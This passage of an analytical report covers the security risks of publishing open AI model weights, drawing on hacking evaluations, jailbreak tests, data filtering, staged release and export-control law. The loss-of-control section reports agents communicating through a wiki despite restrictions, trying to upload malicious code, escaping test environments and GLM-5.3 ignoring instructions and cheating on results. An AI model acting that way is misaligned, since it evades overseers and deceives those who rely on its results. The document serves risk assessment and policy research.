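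Developers can still delay a release. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public in the spring of 2026 because it considered existing safeguards too weak. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks for safety work. Bostrom was concerned with pausing development, which would put a leading developer at a much greater disadvantage than delaying a release.

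He also warned that laboratories using the same code could build AI systems with the same flaw in their controls. Ordinary software already has this problem, because thousands of products can contain the same public component.

### When AI searches public code for flaws

The many-eyes argument depends on a friendly reader finding a flaw before an attacker does. AI can now do much of the reading for both defenders and attackers. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects on 18 August 2026, and that 1,097 of the findings were critical or high in severity. The security company Clouditera had submitted 56% of the findings. SC Media UK reports that some of the flaws were about 40 years old, so decades of public access had not exposed them.

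Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to secure their software. In a 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. That total covers the partners' own products, not only open-source code. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, though only 1,094 were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

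Finding a flaw protects users only once a maintainer has fixed it and they have installed the fix. The finder customarily reports the flaw privately and waits up to 90 days before publishing the details. This works if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Clemens Lang, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, argues that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, because someone else who asks a model a similar question will probably get a similar answer.

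The fix can also reveal the flaw, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, leaving users less time to update. Attacks on one pair of WordPress flaws began within hours of the fix, according to The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in*.

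The most serious case so far involved PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released an emergency update for two flaws that let an attacker take over a server. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in finding the problem. At least one of the flaws affected every version from the past decade. Attackers were already using the flaws that day, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026), and some governments took their websites offline. Every site owner had to protect their server before attackers reached it.

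Repairs are far behind discoveries. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the company's count on 22 May as 1,596 flaws reported to 281 open-source projects and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports to 680 projects and 629 patches. The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

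The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken or recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's register now includes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check the details against it once they are public. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is human capacity to check and fix flaws, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

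Making code private would not solve this. Nobody can recall the copies already in use, and a skilled attacker can study a finished program without its source. Staffing seems to matter more than secrecy. Mozilla, which pays people to work on the open-source Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos. Companies using Anthropic's security tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) says that PHP depends on a few volunteers working in their free time, and calls for companies to contribute money and staff.

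Bug finders can also do more of the fixing and checking themselves. The security firm Trail of Bits sends proposed fixes with its reports. Its work on 2,036 potential bugs has led to 466 merged fixes, about twice the patch rate on Anthropic's dashboard, although the projects and bugs differ. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects before sending any out.

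## What harm can follow once weights are public?

A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can't undo the release. It can delete the file from its own page, but it can't reach the copies on other people's machines, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on. It also can't count on users to replace their copies with a fixed version, as most users of faulty software eventually do. People worry most about what those copies could do in hacking and biology, and about AI systems that escape their operators' control.

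### What the developer gives up

After launching a closed model, its developer can still detect misuse, repair safeguards when someone finds a way round them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that developers lose these options permanently when they publish the weights. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

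A developer that wrongly withholds a harmless model can fix the mistake by publishing it later, but it can't take back a dangerous model once the weights are public. The developer also has to guess what the model will be able to do in the future, since better agent software can let the same weights do more.

How long the danger lasts probably depends on the field. A model that can break into today's systems should become less useful to attackers as software makers fix flaws, but one that could really help someone make a biological virus might stay dangerous for much longer.

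Closed services usually train their models to refuse some requests, use separate filters to check what users send and what the model answers, and can ban accounts. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and people who can retrain the model can remove them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that this is true even when the refusals hold up well against cleverly worded requests. A company that hosts an open model can add its own filters, but an attacker can use the model elsewhere.

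Nobody has an overall view of how people use copies of public weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that sites such as Hugging Face help outsiders track derivative models. But this works only for models that people choose to publish, and someone who modifies a model to commit a crime won't upload it. The lack of monitoring makes misuse harder to stop and to measure.

### How good open models are at hacking

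The evidence is strongest for hacking, because testers can give a model a computer system to attack and see whether it gets in. AISI's July 2026 study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months before it.

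The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The range of four to seven months comes from these two results. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, both because it has fewer tests of that kind and because a model may stall from losing track of a long plan rather than from being unable to hack.

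Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. An attacker who can afford many more attempts may make up for some of the difference in skill between the models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack the system. The score counts partial progress, from crashing the program to taking it over. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

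Scores that give partial credit can hide whether a model ever achieves full control. UK AI Security Institute and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not achieve full control on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did on 20. On a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. No one was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the two institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has a way in.

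Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after training it specifically to find security flaws. On 17 September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

In tests for Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On this measure, an open model nearly matched the one that Anthropic had withheld from the public less than five months earlier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells closed models, but CAISI and the Japanese institute do not sell models, and their findings are consistent with it.

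Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's October estimate for Epoch AI, a lag of six to seven months, was based on this model. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Open models may be closer to the frontier at building a single exploit than at completing a whole attack, and AISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. We can't tell from the July and October estimates whether the gap has widened, because they are based on different models and tests.

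### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on a current product, Firefox. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before it sends users the updated browser, which gives attackers time to study them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls this interval the "patch gap" and examines whether an open model could exploit it without expert help.

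In one test, GLM-5.3 was given a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out. It was told to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and then worked alone to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) lists the six versions the model attacked, which were all those current between 17 September and 26 October. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six, using about $1,000 of computing each time.

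The attacks took between 12 and 48 hours to develop. LINUX.ORG.RU's *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) adds that each one also relied on an unpublished flaw, which the model found itself and used to break out of the browser's protective isolation. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. The researchers spent about $100,000 on a similar attack on Chrome, which failed, so the result doesn't extend to every browser.

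### What the models refuse

Attackers may not need to retrain an open model to misuse it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

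CAISI's results partly explain this. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty openly malicious requests that testers sent it, even when they used well-known tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build an attack step by step and didn't mention a crime. Defenders do the same work to test their own systems. A model that judges requests by their wording will therefore help anyone who describes the task neutrally, whereas the operator of a closed service can at least look at who is asking.

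In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, and its result doesn't hold for closed models in general. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", or reusable ways around the safeguards, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of those models can block a jailbreak once they learn of it. Z.ai can do the same for GLM-5.3 on its own service, but not in copies people have downloaded.

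### Biology

The evidence about biology is much weaker, although the possible harm is greater. When CAISI asked models a set of sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models tested, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, and did not check whether the answers were right.

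A detailed answer may be wrong or already in a textbook. Even a correct one leaves most of the work undone, because making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. To measure the danger properly, researchers would have to give a safe stand-in for the dangerous task to people who have the model and to similar people who have only the internet and books, then compare how far each group gets. Neither CAISI nor SaferAI ran this kind of test, so their results show that GLM-5.2 will discuss the subject but not how much it would help.

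The case for caution in biology therefore rests on Amodei's argument that the harm could be large and hard to defend against. This argument doesn't require strong evidence that today's open models are dangerous, because a developer that waits for such evidence may already have published the weights by the time it arrives. But the same reasoning could justify withholding almost any model unless it includes some estimate of how likely the harm is, which tests of willingness can't provide.

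### Loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they can't readily stop it. Real incidents had occurred by 2026, but the best-documented ones involved closed models, so keeping the weights private did not prevent them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and others that attacked a public software repository and tried to upload malicious code. The break-in at Hugging Face was the most prominent case.

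Open models misbehave in tests too. In Irregular's experiments, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions and, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, cheated to get some of its results. *Wired* reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers had revealed cases of agents escaping from test environments (reprinted by ChinaTechNews.com as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). But surviving outside a test is much harder than breaking its rules, because a model that escaped its operators would still need expensive hardware to run on and some way to avoid being noticed.

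Open weights could make such an escape worse in two ways. A closed model would first have to steal its own weights, which companies guard, whereas an open model could download them. And after an incident at a closed company, investigators can go through the company's logs and change or shut down the model. If an open model caused a similar incident on a private server, the owner might be the only person with a record of it, and nobody could repair the other copies. These are reasons to expect more trouble from open models as they become more capable, but the incidents so far don't test them.

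### Have the attacks come?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favours open models, looked for the rise in successful attacks that we might expect if open models can build working exploits. In a post called "The cyber risk discourse is broken", written more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he found "little public evidence that much has changed". He argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected existing trends to have sped up, with more security incidents but no sudden leap in danger. In his view, the warnings of crippled infrastructure were a testable prediction that looked likely to be wrong.

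A month without visible harm after weights are released is good evidence against an immediate catastrophe, because nobody could have missed hospitals and power companies going down across a country. It is poor evidence against a moderate rise in theft and extortion. Victims may take months to discover a break-in, some never announce it, and attackers have no reason to reveal which model they used.

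Misuse of closed models is better documented. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites Anthropic's reports on criminals and spies who used its models to run attacks. Anthropic could write those reports because the attackers used its service. When an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on private machines, no company can write such a report. We should therefore expect less evidence about open models even if criminals use both kinds equally.

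In late October, a run of serious flaws in widely used software, including the PHP flaws and one in the code-hosting service GitLab, led people to speak of "Black October". Lambert returned to his claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by it but wrote that he was "nervous about it", and he conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software.

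*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of incidents up to the end of November, including a loss of $6.34 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and break-ins at several technology companies, among them the password manager 1Password. It doesn't connect any of these to an open-weight model, and some items, such as a halt to flights after a router upgrade, were not attacks. The only case with a known connection to AI involved a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped to find the PHP problem. The autumn's events make it harder to believe that AI has left security much as it was, but we can't tell from them how much of the damage would have happened if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private.

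Lambert also objects that an exploit is only one step in a crime. An attacker with the Firefox exploit must still get people to visit the page, then use what it steals without getting caught. Saxe answers that most criminal groups aren't limited by any single task, and that private AI agents could help them with many tasks at once, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network. The multi-stage tests are the best evidence on this disagreement. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios and Kimi K3 one of ten runs, so open models can now sometimes carry out a whole attack, at least against a target that isn't actively defended.

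Defenders can use the same models. Delangue of Hugging Face argues that systems which stop one attack can stop many more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast. A writer for Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on defences instead. That may be right in the long run, but even a few months' delay has some value if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

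### Marginal risk

Showing that publishing a model would cause harm requires a comparison with what criminals could do without it. People in these disputes often skip that comparison and infer harm simply because criminals could use the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment can serve as an example of this comparison.

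1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom, and how. Here, criminals would steal passwords from Firefox users through a web page.
2. Estimate the existing risk without the open model. The patch gap is an old weakness, and skilled people could exploit it before GLM-5.3 existed.
3. Examine the existing defences. Firefox isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and Mozilla describes security repairs as ordinary improvements so that they attract less attention.
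4. Look for evidence of the added risk. GLM-5.3 did the work for about $1,000, which is a strong sign that the attack has become easier. But Epoch AI would also need to know what the same attack costs with human experts, older open models or a closed model whose safeguards someone has got round.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk. Mozilla could deliver its repairs sooner after publishing them.
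6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, nobody knows how many criminals would take the trouble, or how many users would visit the page.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. The 2026 tests have much the same limitation. They measure what a model can do far more carefully than earlier work did, but most do not include the comparison in the fourth step.

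Some invented numbers show how much that comparison matters. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into small companies, and 4% of the attempts would succeed if the criminals had a certain new open model.

| What criminals already have (invented figures) | Break-ins a year without the release | Break-ins a year with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable: 1% of attempts succeed | 100 | 400 | 300 |
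| A similar open model: 3.8% succeed | 380 | 400 | 20 |

Releasing the model adds fifteen times as much harm in the first row as in the second, even though the same model would get the same score in any test of its hacking ability. Defence can also change the result. If companies in the second row used the new model to repair enough flaws to bring the success rate down to 3.5%, there would be 350 break-ins, 30 fewer than without the release.

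The added harm also depends on when a comparable model would otherwise become public. Suppose none is available yet, but another developer is sure to publish an equally good one in three months. The release then brings the harm forward by three months and adds about 75 break-ins in total, rather than 300 every year. The estimate therefore depends on the lag between open and closed models, and a developer can make its own release look harmless by assuming that somebody else will soon do the same.

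That assumption leads to the main objection to marginal risk. If fifteen successive releases, each slightly better than the last, each add 20 break-ins a year, together they raise the total from 100 to 400. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model added very little, because it counts the earlier releases as part of what criminals already have. The increases may also be unequal. Models may look almost harmless until a small gain in skill turns a partial exploit into a working one.

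One remedy is to calculate the risk twice, first relative to the tools available today and then relative to those available on a fixed past date. A developer can use the first figure to see what its own decision will change, and everyone can use the second to see how far the danger has grown. In the invented example, a developer that withheld one model would prevent only 20 of the 300 extra break-ins. Preventing most of the rest would require other developers to withhold their models too.

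## What can developers and governments do to lower the risk?

A developer can influence what knowledge a model contains, how hard its safeguards are to remove and who gets to use it first, but only before publishing it. Governments can require such steps or try to stop some releases.

### Filtering the training data

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but this doesn't erase what the model has already learned from its training data. With data filtering, developers remove texts on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model knows much less about the subject if someone gets past its refusals.

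O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology by training language models from scratch, with and without the sensitive texts. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the dataset, and more than 90% pass in this way.
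2. A small language model reads the rest. The researchers had trained it on labelled examples to tell sensitive biology from ordinary biology and other writing. They drop any document that it scores above a set threshold.

The keyword search takes very little computing power, but it also flags harmless texts that mention pathogens. The second stage can return those texts to the training data. It processes only the tenth of the data that the search flagged, so it needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

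Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers trained one version on all the data. For a strictly filtered version, they skipped the second filtering stage and dropped every document that the keyword search had caught, about 8% of the main dataset. For another version, they used both filtering stages in the last phase of training, so they kept almost half of the documents that the keywords alone would have removed from that phase.

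They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are closely related to dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on the public version of this test, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores on subjects outside biology did not noticeably fall.

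The researchers also tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models still resisted it after 10,000 steps.

Filtering works less well if the user supplies the missing information. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage much as an unfiltered model would. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could read it without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but an amateur might want a model mainly to explain and combine what they have found.

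The experiment also measured how well small models recall facts, so we can't tell from it how much filtering would hinder someone trying to make a weapon with a frontier model. Each attempt to restore the filtered knowledge took about 17 hours on two GPUs, far less computing than a government could use.

O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology into the last phase of training, hoping to mislead anyone who later tried to restore the knowledge they had filtered out. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false texts about biology helped the models guess.

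### Why hacking is harder to filter out

A model may never work out a virus's properties for itself, but hacking depends much more on ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Moonshot tried to separate hacking from general coding in Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related material from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026).

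Moonshot then used its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws to compare the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The version without the cuts scored 90.5%, the released model 81% and its predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering reduced the gain over Kimi K3 from 57 points to 48, or by only about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but that is a small obstacle for an attacker who can try many targets.

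Much of the hacking ability most likely came from general coding practice. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Z.ai wanted GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's score for exploiting them also rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, although the company had not intended this. This suggests that a skilled team with suitable training environments and enough chips could train a filtered model to hack after its release.

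Moonshot had set itself the modest goal of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count it met that goal, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The marginal risk of the release may therefore be small. But a developer that measures itself against its rivals can publish a stronger model as soon as one of them does, so this kind of restraint depends on the least careful competitor.

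### Safeguards that survive further training

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it keeps working after someone retrains or edits the model. Filtering the training data achieves this by keeping harmful knowledge out of the model. Other methods try to block the use of harmful knowledge the model already has. In one of them, circuit breaking, developers train small additions to the model that scramble its internal states only when a harmful subject comes up.

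O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and, unlike filtering, still worked when the prompt contained the answer. But it wore off quickly when the researchers trained the model further on harmless encyclopaedia articles. The same training did not have this effect on the filtered models. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own guidelines could therefore remove this kind of safeguard without meaning to, or even noticing.

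The two methods worked best together, though even the combination failed against one mixed attack. Safeguards like these can make misuse harder, perhaps too hard for an amateur, but a developer can't assume they will keep working for as long as the weights exist.

*Open technical problems in open-weight AI model risk management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, describes 16 unsolved problems, from training data to the monitoring of published models, and notes how little research there is on safety tools made for open weights. It recommends that developers publish their methods and evaluations as well as the weights. This would help with data filtering, for example. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote *Deep Ignorance*, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result, so each new team had to start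 from scratch.

### Testing a worsened copy

Since other people will modify a published model, its developer needs to know what they could turn it into. One way to find out is for staff to remove the refusals from a copy of the model, train that copy to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, and then test it.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained copies of them to be more dangerous and tested what they could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the results. The copies were less capable in biology and hacking than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and at most slightly better in biology than other open models. The comparison with o3 shows how capable the model could become, while the comparison with other open models is closer to its marginal risk. If the copies had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could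 still have kept the weights private.

When a company tests how harmful its model could become if modified, the result depends on how hard its staff try. A company eager to publish has little reason to look for the worst version, and attackers may have better tools a year later. An outside tester with access to the weights before release would have less of a conflict of interest.

### What a delay buys

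In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Axios reports that in between, the company tested and strengthened its safety controls and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Giving groups different levels of access is called tiered access. Z.ai also invited maintainers of open-source projects to have a GLM model scan their code for bugs.

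Delaying a release would achieve very little unless defenders get early access, because attackers and defenders would still start on the same day. In the invented example where a release adds 300 break-ins a year, waiting two weeks would prevent about 12 (300 × 14 ÷ 365). If defenders can use the model first, they can repair flaws that attackers would have found with it, and those repairs keep preventing break-ins after the release.

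Two weeks is short for repairs, since maintainers customarily get 90 days. According to noze, by 18 August Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws on its public register, and the rest were still under embargo. Stronger safeguards, Z.ai's other purpose, also lose much of their value on the day of release, when users can start to remove them.

Some defenders had a much longer head start, but it came from access to closed models. Fasano and colleagues describe Project Glasswing, which began in April, as this kind of head start. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, which also gives defenders time, but only if they have access to the closed models. A volunteer maintainer whom neither Anthropic nor Z.ai had invited got no head start from either company.

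OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws, and they can keep this requirement for as long as they like. Z.ai's tiers ended when it published the weights. It could have waited to publish them until maintainers had fixed the most serious flaws, instead of waiting a fixed two weeks. But if a company waits for months, a rival may publish an equally capable model first. The company would then lose customers, and the delay would protect hardly anyone.

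### What the law requires

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that technical safeguards need support from new standards and from a society better prepared for misuse. So far, lawmakers have mostly written rules for powerful AI in general, and the effect on open developers varies.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it means for developers of open weights |
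|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 | Lighter duties for open-source models, unless they pose "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Take effect in January 2027 | Broadly similar duties |
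| US federal law on publishing weights | None | Bills in Congress would create duties |
| China's registration rule for exports | In force since 16 October 2026 | Developers must register certain transfers of technology abroad |
| China's wider export controls on AI | Proposed; public comment ended on 15 November | Some technology would need a licence, and some could not leave the country |

The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model that a developer makes available in Europe, including as a download. The developer must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models don't have to write the documentation, but the other duties still apply. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and information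 about the model's design, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, including for commercial purposes.

The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

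It may need to, because a model can be dangerous without using that much computing power. Training takes roughly six calculations for each token and each active weight, meaning a weight that the model uses to process that token. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, but only 40 billion are active at a time. The threshold for a model of that design is therefore:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

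A developer could train such a model on 30 trillion tokens and stay below the threshold, as long as reinforcement learning did not add too much computing. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the same model would need more than 400 trillion tokens to reach it. The open model that CAISI ranked first for hacking in September therefore probably falls outside California's law. The law's main duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out nonprofits such as Ai2. Publishing its weights does not exempt a company that is above both thresholds.

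Rules that apply before release are better suited to open models than penalties afterward. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but the developer can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. In the US, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

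Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. This principle is sensible, though open developers would find it harder to meet. A closed developer can satisfy a regulator by monitoring its users, whereas an open developer would have to show that the model is acceptably safe without monitoring.

### Export controls

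An export control lets a government stop a company from sending a technology to certain people or countries. It can work for a closed model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department said the company needed a licence before any foreigner could use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic cut off all customers worldwide because it had no way to check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

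Anthropic could obey because it ran the models itself, but nobody could do the same for GLM-5.3, whose users run it on their own machines. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they apply at the right points in the chain. The obvious points are the supply of chips for training and the period before publication, when the developer still holds the only copy.

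The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule reflected this limit by controlling some advanced closed weights but excluding published ones. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. To control open weights directly, a government would have to make developers check who downloads them. Just Security argues that this would destroy what makes open models useful and still do little about misuse at home. Downloaders could also pass the weights to people the developer had never checked.

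The American debate in the summer of 2026 was mainly about Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting such models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials wanted restrictions in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models. That may be a legitimate trade complaint, but such a rule would restrict Chinese models even if they were harmless, and it would not cover dangerous American models.

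Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping export controls and putting more responsibility on firms that provide access to models. These firms can check customers and watch for attacks, even if they did not train the model. This could reduce casual misuse, because a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro is too big for most people to run on their own hardware. It would not stop a group that can rent or steal the machines to run one.

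China promotes open models but also wants more control over them. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, which the commerce ministry does not count as an export, but sending restricted technology abroad for someone to run locally would count as one.

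The draft leaves out technology that is already public, so it would not affect existing copies of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its effect on their successors is less clear. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that some developers would need a licence before they first publish. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

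The effect of the draft rules would depend largely on how officials classify a general model that can write malicious code but was not built for it. Moonshot announced its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the draft appeared. The timing may be a coincidence, but a developer that expects such rules has a good reason to show that it has removed hacking material.

### Would a ban work?

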